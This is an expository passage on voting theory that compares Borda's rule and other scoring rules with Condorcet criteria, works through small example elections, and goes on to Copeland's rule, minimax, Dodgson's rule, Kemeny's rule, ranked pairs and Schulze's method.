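### Ballots that leave candidates out

The proofs above assume that every voter ranks every candidate. Fox and Bruyns compare several ways of scoring ballots that rank only some candidates, and the choice of method can determine whether the Condorcet loser is kept out of first place.

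Suppose a voter names only one of three candidates under Borda's scale of 3, 2 and 1. What Fox and Bruyns call the untreated count gives that candidate 3 points and the others none. The modified count gives the named candidate only 1 point and the others none. The averaged count, which the philosopher Michael Dummett introduced, gives the named candidate 3 points and splits the remaining 3 equally, so the others get 1.5 each.

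The first two counts can put a Condorcet loser first. Suppose, for example, that four voters name only x, three have the ballot yzx and three have zyx. Candidate x loses to both rivals by 6 to 4. The untreated count gives x 18 points and the others 15 each, because the four voters who named only x gave nothing to its rivals. The averaged count leaves x at 18 but raises y and z to 21 each.

The modified count fails for the opposite reason, because it gives short ballots too little weight. Suppose two voters rank the candidates xyz, two rank them xzy, five name only y, and five name only z. Voters who name only z express no preference between x and y, so x loses to y by 5 to 4, and it loses to z by the same score. The modified count still puts x first, with 12 points from its four full ballots against 11 each for y and z. The averaged count puts x last, with 27 points against 28.5 each for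 y and z.

The averaged count always keeps the Condorcet loser below the average score. Splitting the leftover points has the same effect as giving any two unranked candidates half a vote each in the contest between them. This leaves the margins unchanged, and each ballot still distributes the same number of points. A candidate's score is still the average plus half the sum of their margins, so a candidate whose margins are all negative scores below average. Gärdenfors's version of Borda's rule treats tied candidates the same way.

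### Checking a Borda ranking

Borda scores alone can sometimes show that a candidate is not a Condorcet loser. On the scale that gives last place 0 points, the average score is half the number of voters multiplied by one less than the number of candidates, and a candidate who reaches it cannot be a Condorcet loser. If the second-placed candidate is below the average, the pairwise contests need checking. In the five-voter election c has 4 points against an average of 5, and in the ten-candidate election it has 99 against 108. In Borda's own example, B is second with exactly the average score of 21, so it is not a Condorcet loser.

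For a Condorcet loser to avoid last place, its defeats must be narrow and some other candidate must lose a contest more heavily. Narrow defeats alone are not enough. Lahiri gives an election with five voters and four candidates in which every contest ends 3 to 2. With 1 point for last place on a ballot, the Borda scores are 14, 13, 12 and 11, and the Condorcet loser has the 11. When all the margins are equal, the scores depend only on the number of wins. The Condorcet loser has none and every other candidate has at least one, so it finishes alone in last place.

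The loser can rank above a candidate who beat it only if that candidate did worse than the loser against the rest of the field. More exactly, Borda's rule ranks a loser c above a rival b if c's total margin against the remaining candidates exceeds b's by more than twice the margin by which b beat c. In the five-voter election, b beat c by 1, so the difference between their totals must be more than 2. It is 4, because c lost to a by 1 and b lost to a by 5.

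The August 2022 special election for Alaska's US House seat is a real example. Alaska did not use Borda's rule, but Fox and Bruyns list the ballots for the three main candidates, without write-ins. Many voters named only one candidate, so the averaged count is appropriate. On the scale of 2, 1 and 0, Nick Begich has 211,643.5 points, Mary Peltola 186,857 and Sarah Palin 167,299.5. Peltola is second but below the average of 188,600, so going by her score alone, she could be a Condorcet loser.

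Begich beat Peltola by 8,555 votes and Palin by 37,532, and Peltola beat Palin by 5,069. Palin is therefore the Condorcet loser, and Borda's rule ranks her last. She lost narrowly to Peltola but heavily to Begich. With her own results unchanged, she would have finished above Peltola only if Begich had beaten Peltola by more than 47,670 votes.

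## What changing the points can and cannot do

Borda's rule ranks the Condorcet loser second in the five-voter election, which raises the question of whether different points would prevent this. With three candidates, every scoring rule is equivalent to one that gives 1 point for first place, s for second and 0 for last, where s lies between 0 and 1. For example, subtracting 1 from each value in the scale 4, 2, 1 gives 3, 1, 0, and dividing by 3 then gives 1, 1/3, 0. Borda's rule has s = 1/2.

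The extreme values of s give two well-known rules. Plurality, the ordinary way of voting, has s = 0, so a candidate gets a point only from ballots that put it first. Antiplurality has s = 1, so a candidate gets a point from every ballot that doesn't put it last. Both rules work the same way with more candidates.

In the running example, the three abc ballots and two cab ballots give a 3 + 2s points, b 3s and c 2. Candidate a comes first whatever s is. Candidate c finishes ahead of b if s is below 2/3 and behind b if s is above it. With the points 4, 3, 0, for example, a has 18, b has 9 and c has 8, which is the majority order. Changing the points can therefore correct this election, but a group has to choose its points before it sees the ballots, and every choice fails to produce the majority order in some other election.

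### Condorcet's 81 voters

Condorcet discussed Borda's method in 1785 without naming its inventor. In the passage that Barnett translates, he granted that a good choice of values could avoid many of the difficulties of ordinary elections, but he denied that it could avoid them all. His example has 81 voters:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 30 | A, B, C |
| 1 | A, C, B |
| 10 | C, A, B |
| 29 | B, A, C |
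| 10 | B, C, A |
| 1 | C, B, A |

A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. B beats C by 69 to 12. A scoring rule ignores these contests and uses only the number of times each candidate occupies each place:

| Candidate | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31 | 39 | 11 |
| B | 39 | 31 | 11 |
| C | 11 | 11 | 59 |

A and B have the same number of last places, and B has eight more first places and eight fewer second places. B therefore leads A by eight times the difference between the points for first and second place. Under Borda's rule, B has 109 points and A has 101. Any other rule that gives more points for first place than for second also puts B ahead. Only antiplurality, which gives the same number of points for both places, ties them, at 70 points each.

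The same comparison works for any two candidates. A candidate's count for place r is the number of ballots that rank the candidate in place r or higher. If B's count is at least as large as A's for every r, and larger for some r, then B outscores A under every scheme in which each place earns more points than the next. This is because B's lead is the sum, over every place r except the last, of the difference between their counts multiplied by the difference in points between place r and place r + 1. In Condorcet's election, B has 39 first places to A's 31, and each has 70 first and second places combined.

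A smaller election is enough. In *How many voters are needed for paradoxes?*, Weber (2002) looked for the smallest electorates that produce various conflicts between voting rules. One of the elections he found has nine voters, three with the ballot ABC and two each with CAB, BCA and BAC. A beats both rivals by 5 to 4, but A has 3 + 4s points and B has 4 + 3s, so B is ahead for every s below 1. This is one of the five paradoxes in Fishburn's *Paradoxes of voting* (1974). Fishburn's computer simulations suggested that the extreme forms are very rare.

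### Gärdenfors's theorems on scoring rules

Condorcet's election shows that every scoring rule except antiplurality can fail to elect a Condorcet winner. Gärdenfors proved a more general result, with exact limits on the number of candidates and voters. His theorems say that no rule based on adding up points can meet the following conditions:

| Condition | Candidates | Voters |
|---|---|---|
| Weak Condorcet condition | 3 or more | 5 or more |
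| Weak Condorcet condition | 4 or more | 3 or more |
| Strong Condorcet condition | 3 or more | 3 or more |

The proof for three candidates and five voters uses two elections that place opposite requirements on the points. The upper step is the difference between the points for first and second place, and the lower step is the difference between the points for second and last place.

Suppose first that three voters have the ballot xyz and two have yzx. This is the running example with every ballot reversed and the candidates renamed. Candidate x wins both its contests by 3 to 2, so the weak condition requires it to finish alone at the top. Against y, x gains three upper steps on the xyz ballots and loses two upper and two lower steps on the yzx ballots. So x finishes ahead of y only if the upper step is more than twice the lower step.

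Suppose instead that two voters have the ballot xyz, two have zyx and one has yxz. Then y wins both contests by 3 to 2, although only one voter ranks it first. Compared with x, it loses two upper steps on the xyz ballots but gains two lower steps on the zyx ballots and one upper step on the yxz ballot, so it finishes ahead only if the upper step is *less* than twice the lower step. No points satisfy both requirements. If the upper step is exactly twice the lower one, both elections end in a tie at the top, which also violates the weak condition.

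Gärdenfors's theorem also covers scoring rules in which the points for a place depend on which candidate occupies it, such as a rule that gives the status quo a bonus. He takes each of the two elections, exchanges the candidates' names in all six possible ways, and adds up the resulting inequalities. The sums impose the same contradictory conditions on the average upper and lower steps, so favouring one candidate doesn't avoid the contradiction.

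One election with four candidates and three voters is enough to rule out every ordinary scoring rule. The ballots are xyzu, zxyu and yuxz. Candidate x beats each of the others by 2 to 1. But x and y each have one first place, one second place and one third place, so any points scheme gives them the same total, and x can't be the sole winner.

The strong condition is even harder to meet. Gärdenfors omits his proof as tedious, but for ordinary scoring rules a short proof needs only two voters. In the earlier election with the ballots xyz and yzx, x and y must tie for first, above z. Each has one first place, but x's other place is last and y's is second, so they tie only if second and last place are worth the same number of points. If the ballots are xyz and zyx, all three contests are tied, so all three candidates must tie for first. That requires second place to be worth half the combined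 points of first and last place. Both requirements hold only if all places are worth the same, but then z would tie with x and y in the first election too. Adding a voter who ranks all the candidates equally gives three-voter elections, the smallest that Gärdenfors's theorem covers.

### The small exceptions

Gärdenfors notes that the points 4, 2, 1 meet the weak condition when there are three candidates and only three or four voters. The hardest case for three voters is two xyz ballots and one yzx, where x has 9 points and y has 8. With four voters, a Condorcet winner must win each contest by at least 3 to 1, and with three xyz ballots and one yzx, x leads y by 13 to 10. With five voters, three xyz ballots and two yzx give x and y 14 points each. The step from 4 to 2 is exactly twice the step from 2 to 1, so these points come as close as possible to meeting the two requirements in the five-voter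 proof.

If all ballots are strict, the 4, 2, 1 scale also works with six or eight voters, because an even number of voters makes every winning margin at least two. Gärdenfors's theorem includes those electorates only because he allows tied ballots, so he can start with five voters and add others who are indifferent. With strict ballots, the scale fails for every odd number of voters from five up and every even number from ten up.

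A three-member committee with three candidates could therefore ensure that a Condorcet winner comes first by giving 4, 2 and 1 points for first, second and third place. But if two members have the ballot abc and one has cab, a gets 10 points, c gets 6 and b gets 5, so c comes second despite losing both pairwise contests by 2 to 1. Under Borda's rule, b and c would tie. With three voters, a scoring rule guarantees that a Condorcet winner finishes alone at the top only if s is above 0 and below 1/2, and every such value of s puts c ahead of b in this election.

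### Borda's 21 voters

The ballots in Borda's example were one ABC, seven ACB, seven BCA and six CBA. Plurality elects A, the Condorcet loser, with 8 votes to 7 for B and 6 for C. In his memoir, translated by Barnett, Borda explained that B and C had split the votes of the 13 electors who preferred both to A. He compared them to two athletes who wear each other out and then lose to a third who is weaker than either.

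The example also shows that a small weight on second place can change the result. With the points 1, s, 0, A has 8, B has 7 + 7s and C has 6 + 14s. If s is below 1/7, A comes first, B second and C third. If s is above 1/7, the order is C, B, A, which is the majority order. At s = 1/7, all three have 8 points. The points 7, 1, 0 therefore give a three-way tie, while 6, 1, 0 are enough to put A, the Condorcet loser, last.

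Readers may meet the example in other forms. Doi and Nakamura print a version in which all eight of A's supporters vote ABC. A still wins under plurality and loses both pairwise contests by 13 to 8. But B now beats C by 15 to 6, which makes B the Condorcet winner. B also wins under Borda's rule, with 28 points to C's 19 and A's 16. In the original, C is both the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner. Weber attributes a 12-voter election to Borda, with five ballots of ACB, four of BCA and three of CBA. Weber also found by search that nine is the smallest number of voters for which plurality gives the order A, B, C and Borda's rule gives the reverse.

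### How unequal steps can elect the loser

Plurality is an extreme rule, but more moderate departures from Borda's points can also put the loser in first place. This happens because pairs of opposite ballots, such as yxz and zxy, can change the scores without changing the margins. Each pair adds one vote to both sides of every contest, but it gives 1 point to each of the two candidates at the ends and 2s points to the candidate in the middle. These amounts are equal only when s = 1/2. Under any other scoring rule, enough opposite ballots can lift a candidate to the top without improving its margin against anyone.

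If s is above 1/2, the pairs favour the candidate in the middle. Doi and Nakamura give an election of this kind. One voter has the ballot zyx, which makes x the Condorcet loser. Then b voters have yxz and another b have zxy. Candidate x still loses each contest by one vote. The scores are:

- x: 2bs
- y: b + s
- z: b + 1

Candidate x finishes first when b(2s − 1) is greater than 1. With the points 4, 3, 0, s is 3/4, so b must be more than 2. With b = 3, there are seven voters, and x wins with 18 points against 16 for z and 15 for y, although it loses both pairwise contests by 4 to 3. The same 4, 3, 0 points put the loser last in the running example.

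If s is below 1/2, the pairs favour the candidates at the ends. Another of Doi and Nakamura's elections starts with one xzy ballot and two zyx ballots, so that x loses both contests by 2 to 1. It then adds b pairs of xzy and yzx. The scores are:

- x: b + 1
- y: b + 2s
- z: 2 + s + 2bs

Candidate x always outscores y, because 2s is less than 1, and outscores z when b(1 − 2s) is greater than 1 + s. Setting b = 3 is again enough when the points are 4, 1 and 0. Four of the nine voters then rank the candidates xzy, three rank them yzx and two rank them zyx. Candidate x loses both pairwise contests 5 to 4 but wins on points, with 16 to z's 15 and y's 14.

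With three candidates, every scoring rule except Borda's can elect a Condorcet loser. Fishburn and Gehrlein (1976) showed that this holds for any number of candidates from three upwards in *Borda's rule, positional voting, and Condorcet's simple majority principle*. Kamwa and Valognes (2016), in *Scoring rules and preference restrictions*, call the election of a Condorcet loser the "Strong Borda Paradox", after Borda, who objected to it.

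### The same result for Condorcet winners

J. H. Smith showed the counterpart for winners in 1973, that Borda's rule is the only scoring rule under which a Condorcet winner never finishes last. With three candidates, each result follows from the other. Reversing every ballot turns a Condorcet loser into a Condorcet winner. Scoring the reversed ballots 1, s, 0 gives the reverse of the ranking that the original ballots give under 1, 1 − s, 0. So if the rule with some value of s elects a Condorcet loser, the rule with 1 − s puts that same candidate, now the Condorcet winner, last on the reversed ballots. Borda's rule has s = 1/2, so it is its own counterpart.

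Reversing every ballot in the seven-voter election above gives three zxy ballots, three yxz and one xyz. Candidate x now beats both rivals by 4 to 3. Under the points 4, 1, 0, x gets 10 points, y gets 13 and z gets 12.

If a rule drops the lowest scorer and counts again, a Condorcet winner in last place would be eliminated immediately. Goto and Nakada (2026), in *Iterative Elimination of Borda Losers*, credit Smith with the theorem that, among procedures that repeatedly eliminate candidates by their scores, only those that use Borda scores always keep the Condorcet winner.

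Saari shows that with three candidates, every combination of pairwise results and final ranking can occur under any scoring rule other than Borda's. For example, if the majority order is a, b, c, each of the six strict rankings, even c, b, a, can result from some set of ballots. Borda's rule allows only three of them: a, b, c; a, c, b; and b, a, c. With more candidates, some other scoring rules also exclude certain combinations, but Saari proves that any conflict between the pairwise results and the final ranking that can arise under Borda's rule can also arise under every other scoring rule.

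### A loser who stays near the top under every scheme

In the running example, a group could avoid c's second place by choosing s above 2/3. But suppose two more voters arrive with the ballots acb and bca. These ballots are opposite, so all the margins stay the same, and c now loses both contests by 4 to 3.

| Candidate | First | Second | Last | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 + 2s |
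| c | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 + 2s |
| b | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 + 3s |

The Condorcet loser, c, leads b by 1 − s points. Every scoring rule that gives more points for first place than for second therefore ranks c second, and antiplurality ties c with b for last. So with three candidates, no scoring rule meets either "loser last" or "majority order".

Adding candidates doesn't change this. If we add any number of candidates at the top of all seven ballots, in the same order each time, c still loses every contest. The points for the last three places decide the order of b and c, and c's lead over b is the points for third-to-last place minus the points for second-to-last place. That difference can be zero but not negative, so c never finishes alone in last place.

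Choosing different points can change which elections produce a ranking that conflicts with the pairwise contests, and with three voters it can ensure that the Condorcet winner comes first. But no choice of points makes the lower places always agree with the pairwise contests, so a group that needs this has to use another kind of rule.

### How many voters it takes

Near Borda's points, the Condorcet loser can win only in a large electorate. With s = 0.51, b must be more than 50 in the election with pairs of yxz and zxy, so that election needs at least 103 voters. Another arrangement might need fewer, but at least 77. When s is above 1/2, a candidate's score is at most s times the number of votes it gets in its two pairwise contests. A Condorcet loser gets at most n − 1 of these votes from n voters, so its score is at most s(n − 1), while the average score is n(1 + s)/3. To win, it must at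 least reach the average, which requires n to be at least 3s/(2s − 1), or 76.5 when s is 0.51.

Weber states that as s approaches 1/2, the number of voters needed to put a Condorcet winner last grows without limit. Reversing the ballots shows that the same is true for electing a Condorcet loser. So a small committee that uses points very close to Borda's can't elect a Condorcet loser.

For this reason, Borda's rule is unique only if a rule must work for electorates of every size. Okamoto and Sakai (2019), in *The Borda rule and the pairwise-majority-loser revisited*, proved that for any fixed number of voters, some other scoring rule also never selects the pairwise-majority loser. With three candidates and six voters, no scoring rule does. But each rule other than Borda's can fail at every electorate size above some threshold, which depends on the rule.

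With three candidates and six voters, a Condorcet loser can't win alone for any s from 0 to 1. It gets at most two votes in each of its two contests, or four in total, which is 2n/3 for n = 6 voters. For any n, a candidate with at most 2n/3 votes in its two contests can't score above the average. Each first place gives it two votes, so it has at most n/3 first places, which is the average score under plurality (s = 0). Each first or second place gives it at least one vote, so it has at most 2n/3 of these, which is the average under antiplurality (s = 1). Its score and the average both change linearly with s, so its score isn't above the average for any s in between. With six voters, it can still tie for first under plurality if each candidate has two first places.

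In a three-candidate election, this test needs only the pairwise table. If the Condorcet loser's row adds up to no more than two thirds of the number of voters, no scoring rule would have elected it outright. In Borda's example, A's row adds up to 16 and two thirds of 21 is 14, so the test doesn't rule out a win for A. Diss and Tlidi study conditions of this kind in *Another perspective on Borda's paradox* (2016), using pairwise margins to identify elections in which no scoring rule would elect the Condorcet loser.

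### No second-best scoring rule

Doi and Nakamura say that one scoring rule dominates another if the other selects a Condorcet loser in every election where the first does, and in at least one more. Borda's rule dominates all the others because it never selects a Condorcet loser. They prove that no other scoring rule dominates anything. For any scoring rule other than Borda's, and any rival rule, there is an election in which the first rule elects the Condorcet loser alone and the rival doesn't elect it. A group that won't use Borda's rule therefore can't justify choosing points close to Borda's on the grounds that such a rule elects the loser only in elections where a cruder rule would too.

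Take the points 5, 2, 0, where s is 2/5, and compare them with plurality. In Borda's election, plurality elects the loser A, while 5, 2, 0 puts A last, with 40 points against 49 for B and 58 for C. Doi and Nakamura's construction also provides an election with the opposite result. It has 37 voters:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 15 | x, z, y |
| 13 | y, z, x |
| 3 | y, x, z |
| 3 | z, x, y |
| 3 | z, y, x |

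Candidate x loses both pairwise contests by 19 to 18. Under 5, 2, 0, it wins with 87 points against 86 each for y and z. Under plurality, y wins with 16 first places, while x has 15 and z has 6. The same thing happens, in a much larger election, if a second place is worth 0.499 of a first place instead of 2/5. The theorem compares rules only by which elections they get wrong, not by how many. Rules closer to Borda's may still elect the loser less often, and probability calculations suggest that they do.

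With four candidates, opposite ballots aren't always enough to show that a rule can elect a candidate who loses every pairwise contest. Gärdenfors describes a variant of Borda's rule that squares the scores 3, 1, −1, −3 but keeps their signs, giving 9, 1, −1, −9. Each pair of opposite ballots still gives every candidate a total of zero, as under Borda's rule. Doi and Nakamura instead extend a three-candidate election. The top three scores, 9, 1 and −1, are equivalent to 1, 1/5 and 0, so we can start with an election in which those points elect the loser x.

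The procedure adds a fourth candidate, w, in three steps:

1. Put w last on all the ballots of the three-candidate election. Candidate x still scores more than y and z, but it beats w, so it is no longer a Condorcet loser.
2. Add three more groups of the same size, with w third in one, second in another and first in the last. Within each group, all six orders of x, y and z appear equally often. These groups don't affect the comparisons among x, y and z, and they bring x and w level in their contest. Since w has now been in every place equally often, its score is exactly average, and x's is higher.
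3. Add one voter with the ballot wzyx. Now x loses to w by one vote and is a Condorcet loser again. If the groups are large enough, this single ballot can't overturn x's lead in points.

Groups of 54 voters are large enough for the squared scores. In the first group, 24 voters rank the candidates xzyw, 18 rank them yzxw and 12 rank them zyxw. The other three groups and the final voter bring the total to 217 voters. Candidate x loses to w by 109 to 108 and to both y and z by 112 to 105, but still finishes first with 15 points, ahead of w with 9, z with −11 and y with −13.

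The points for the top three places may go down in equal steps, or may be equivalent under the two rules being compared. In those cases, Doi and Nakamura use the bottom places, or average the points for all the middle places, to find a smaller election that can be extended in the same way. They construct an election directly for the one remaining case, in which each rule gives all the places between first and last the same points.

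## Rules built on pairwise contests, tested one by one

Many rules start from the pairwise contests instead of from points for places on the ballot. Six of the best known are Copeland's rule, minimax, Dodgson's rule, Kemeny's rule, ranked pairs and Schulze's method. All six meet the weak Condorcet condition, but they differ in how they treat ties and the lower places. In the running example, with three abc ballots and two cab, Copeland's rule, Kemeny's rule, ranked pairs and Schulze's method produce the majority order a, b, c. Minimax and Dodgson's rule produce a, c, b, which puts c, the Condorcet loser, second, as Borda's rule does.

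### Copeland's rule

Copeland's rule, which dates from 1951, gives a candidate one point for each pairwise win and half a point for each tie, and ranks candidates by their totals. In the running example, a has 2 points, b has 1 and c has 0.

Under Copeland's rule, a Condorcet winner among k candidates has k − 1 points. Everyone else has lost to it and has at most k − 2, so the winner is alone in first place. A Condorcet loser has no points, and everyone else has at least one for beating it, so the loser is alone in last place. Likewise, if the candidates split into two groups and every member of one beats all g members of the other, each member of the winning group has at least g points and each member of the losing group has at most g − 1. Copeland's rule therefore meets "group above group", and so also meets the majority-order requirement.

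Copeland's rule fails the strong condition in the two-voter election with the ballots xyz and yzx, where x ties with both rivals and y beats z. Candidate y gets one and a half points, x gets one and z gets half a point, so the rule ranks them y, x, z. The strong condition requires x to share first place. The result does satisfy Barberà and Bossert's condition for intermediate winners, which requires a rule to choose y alone in this election.

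Giving a full point for a tie removes the failure. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* lists the resulting rule separately, under the name of the medieval philosopher Ramon Llull. A candidate's score is the number of rivals that don't beat it. An unbeaten candidate has k − 1 points and a beaten one has at most k − 2, so if any candidates are unbeaten, exactly those candidates rank first. A Condorcet loser still has no points, and the argument about groups still holds. Llull's version therefore both meets the strong condition and puts the loser last, which none of the six rules does in its usual form. But like every rule that meets the strong condition, it ranks d first in the earlier six-voter election, where d ties with everyone, and it still does so if all the voters reverse their ballots.

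Both versions ignore the size of each victory, so they often leave candidates tied. Felsenthal (2010), in *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures*, gives an election with 33 voters that shows how much this can hide:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 12 | b, c, d, a |
| 11 | a, b, c, d |
| 4 | c, a, d, b |
| 2 | b, c, a, d |
| 2 | d, b, a, c |
| 2 | d, a, b, c |

Here a beats b by 17 to 16, b beats c by 29 to 4, and c beats a by 18 to 15. All three beat d: a by 17 to 16, b by 25 to 8, and c by 29 to 4. Copeland's rule ties a, b and c with two points each, even though c loses to b by 25 votes and b would be the Condorcet winner if one voter switched from preferring a to preferring b.

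### Minimax

Minimax, which some authors call maximin, ranks each candidate x by its worst pairwise result, the lowest of its margins m(x, y). The candidate whose lowest margin is highest comes first. In the 33-voter election, the lowest margins are −1 for b, −3 for a, and −25 for both c and d. So b comes first, a second, and c ties for third with d, the Condorcet loser.

Minimax meets the strong condition. A Condorcet winner's worst margin is positive and everyone else's is negative. If there is no Condorcet winner, any unbeaten candidate must have tied at least once, so its worst margin is 0, while a beaten candidate's is below 0. All the unbeaten candidates, and no others, therefore rank first.

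But when every candidate has lost to someone, minimax can elect the Condorcet loser. The following election has nine voters:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 2 | d, a, b, c |
| 1 | a, b, c, d |
| 1 | d, b, c, a |
| 2 | b, c, a, d |
| 1 | d, c, a, b |
| 2 | c, a, b, d |

Candidate d is first on four ballots and last on five, so it loses each of its contests by 5 to 4. Among the others, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 6 to 3. The worst defeat is by 1 vote for d and by 3 votes for each of the others, so minimax elects d, even though a majority of the voters rank it last. Borda's rule puts d last, with 12 points against 14 each for a, b and c.

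With four candidates, d can't win alone in a smaller electorate. Each rival must lose a contest by more than d's worst loss, and can only lose to another rival, so the three rivals must form a cycle. If the number of voters n is odd, d loses by at least 1, so the margins in the cycle are at least 3. The winning sides of the cycle's three contests then need at least 3(n + 3)/2 votes in total. Each ballot can agree with at most two of the three results, so the ballots supply at most 2n of these votes, and n must be at least 9. If n is even, the margins in the cycle must be at least 4, so n must be at least 12. Three voters are enough for d to tie for first. With the ballots abcd, bcad and dcab, d loses every contest by 2 to 1, but all four candidates have a worst margin of −1.

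The only minimax winner loses to every other option in an 11-voter example from Felsenthal and in another example from *Social choice rules driven by propositional logic* (2011). Felsenthal rejects minimax for this reason. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) defends the rule on the grounds that the minimax winner is the candidate who would need the fewest new voters, all ranking it first, to become the Condorcet winner. That number is one more than the candidate's largest margin of defeat. In the nine-voter election, d needs two new voters and each of the others needs four, so minimax elects d even though it wins no contest.

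With three candidates, minimax can't put a Condorcet loser first, because at least one of the other two is unbeaten, but it can easily put the loser second. In the running example, the worst margins are +1 for a, −1 for c and −5 for b, so c comes second. More generally, suppose the majority order is a, b, c, and a beats b by s and c by t, while b beats c by u. Minimax ranks c second whenever s is greater than both t and u. Borda's rule does so only when s is greater than t + 2u. So in these elections minimax ranks the loser second whenever Borda's rule does, and in some other cases. For example, with two abc ballots and one cab ballot, minimax ranks c second, whereas Borda's rule ties b and c.

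A group can avoid this by using minimax only to pick a winner, then removing that candidate from all the ballots and applying the rule again to fill second place, and so on. In the running example, minimax picks a first, and b then beats c for second place. If there is a majority order, repeated selection produces it under any rule that meets the weak condition, because the candidate who belongs in each place is the Condorcet winner among those who remain. Repeated selection does not help in the nine-voter election, where minimax picks d first.

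### Dodgson's rule

Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, proposed his rule in 1876, apparently without knowing of Condorcet's work, according to *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022). A candidate's Dodgson score is the smallest number of swaps of adjacent candidates on the ballots needed to make that candidate the Condorcet winner. The candidate with the lowest score wins. *Exact Complexity of the Winner Problem for Young Elections* points out that the scores can also be used to compare any two candidates, so they give a full ranking. A Condorcet winner scores 0 and nobody else does, so the rule satisfies the weak condition.

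In the running example, b lost to a by 5 to 0, so b needs three more votes against a, at one swap each. Candidate c needs one more vote against each rival, and gains both in two swaps by moving from last to first on one abc ballot. The scores are 0 for a, 2 for c and 3 for b, so c, the Condorcet loser, comes second.

*Single-Peaked Opinion Updates* (2022) gives another election, with single-peaked ballots, in which Dodgson's rule ranks another candidate below the Condorcet loser. Ballots are single-peaked if the candidates can be placed on a line so that each voter's support falls as you move away from their favourite in either direction. The running example also has this property, with the candidates in the order b, a, c. This result can therefore occur even when voters agree on what separates the candidates.

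Dodgson's rule fails the strong condition in the two-voter election with ballots xyz and yzx. With two voters, a candidate needs both votes to beat a rival. Candidate y needs one swap, x needs two and z needs three, so y wins alone even though x is also unbeaten. The weak Dodgson variant, which *Single-Peaked Opinion Updates* also discusses, counts only the swaps a candidate needs to become unbeaten. Every unbeaten candidate then scores 0 and every beaten one at least 1, so the variant meets the strong condition. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* treats Dodgson's rule as equivalent to minimax when there are three candidates, but in the two-voter election only the weak version agrees with minimax.

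In the nine-voter election, Dodgson's rule puts d last. Candidate d needs one more vote against each of three rivals, which takes three swaps, while a, b and c each need only two more votes against the one candidate that beat them. Larger margins in the cycle change this. The same six ballots can produce them with 21 voters:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 4 | d, a, b, c |
| 3 | a, b, c, d |
| 3 | d, b, c, a |
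| 4 | b, c, a, d |
| 3 | d, c, a, b |
| 4 | c, a, b, d |

Candidate d now loses each contest by 11 to 10, and moving it from last to first on one ballot, which takes three swaps, still makes it the Condorcet winner. Candidates a, b and c each lose one contest in the cycle by 14 to 7, so each needs four more votes against the candidate that beat it. A swap changes one vote in one contest, so their scores are 4. Dodgson's rule elects d, whose score is 3.

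Felsenthal also concludes that Dodgson's rule can elect a Condorcet loser, but the example in the review, credited to Fishburn, does not show this. The example has seven voters and eight candidates, one of whom, x, loses to each of the others by 4 to 3. Felsenthal gives x a score of 4, the number of swaps that lift it from fifth place to first on one ballot. But x needs one more vote against each of its seven rivals, so its score is 7, while each of the others scores 6. Dodgson's rule therefore ranks x last. Tripling every ballot leaves the percentages in every contest unchanged, but x then wins with a score of 14, against 15 for each of the others.

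### Kemeny's rule

John Kemeny's rule, published in 1959, chooses the ranking without ties that has the fewest disagreements with the ballots. A ballot adds one disagreement for each pair of candidates it puts in the opposite order from the ranking.

In the 33-voter election, the losing sides in the six contests received 63 votes in total, so every ranking has at least 63 disagreements. Because of the cycle, every ranking also goes against at least one majority. Overruling the 17-to-16 majority for a over b adds one disagreement, fewer than overruling any other. The ranking b, c, a, d overrules only that majority, so it is the Kemeny ranking, with 64 disagreements.

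Swapping two neighbours in a ranking affects only the disagreements about that pair. If a candidate stands immediately below one it beat, swapping them reduces the total number of disagreements, so this never happens in a Kemeny ranking. A Condorcet winner must therefore come first, since anywhere else it would stand immediately below a candidate it beat. A Condorcet loser must come last, since anywhere else it would stand immediately above a candidate that beat it.

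Kemeny's rule also meets "group above group". If a ranking placed any member of the losing group above a member of the winning group, two neighbours somewhere in it would be in that order, and swapping them would reduce the total. Phung and Hamel (2024), in *Optimal Majority Rules and Quantitative Condorcet Properties of Setwise Kemeny Voting Schemes*, list this property as the extended Condorcet criterion. They also consider a variant that counts disagreements about which of any three candidates is best. This variant can fail to put a Condorcet winner first, and it also fails the Condorcet loser criterion.

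Several rankings can tie for the fewest disagreements. In the nine-voter election, these are abcd, bcad and cabd. *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* (Young and Levenglick, 1977) and *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) both count a candidate as a winner if it is first in at least one of the best rankings, so a, b and c all win here. Candidate d is last in every Kemeny ranking. A committee that needs a single list can choose among the three rankings by lot.

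Young and Levenglick argue for Kemeny's rule by considering how groups combine. Suppose two committees rank the same candidates separately and share at least one best ranking. Under Kemeny's rule, the best rankings for the combined committee are exactly the ones they share. Young and Levenglick proved that Kemeny's rule is the only one with this property that also treats all candidates alike and respects the pairwise contest between any two neighbours in the ranking. Borda's rule has the property too, but does not respect those contests.

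Kemeny's rule guarantees less for candidates who are not neighbours in the ranking. Phung and Hamel report that with ten candidates, every Kemeny ranking can put y above x even if 80 percent of the voters prefer x. If more than 90 percent prefer x, every Kemeny ranking puts x above y. The work of finding a Kemeny ranking also grows quickly with the number of candidates. Five candidates have 120 possible rankings, which a computer can check immediately, but ten have 3,628,800. The general problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast for every large election.

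### Ranked pairs and Schulze's method

Nicolaus Tideman's ranked pairs rule builds a ranking by going through the pairwise victories from the largest margin to the smallest, keeping each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already kept. In the 33-voter election, it first keeps the victories of b over c and c over d, both by 25 votes, then b over d by 17 and c over a by 3. Of the two remaining victories, both by one vote, it discards a over b, which would complete a cycle, and keeps a over d. The resulting ranking is b, c, a, d, the same as under Kemeny's rule.

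Schulze's method ranks candidates by comparing the paths between them. A path from x to y is a sequence of candidates that starts with x and ends with y, and its strength is the lowest margin of any candidate in it over the next. Candidate x ranks above y if the strongest path from x to y is stronger than the strongest path from y to x. In the 33-voter election, b beats c by 25 and c beats a by 3, so the path from b to a through c has a strength of 3. No path from a to b is stronger than the direct one, which has a strength of 1. So b ranks above a even though a beats b, and the full ranking is again b, c, a, d.

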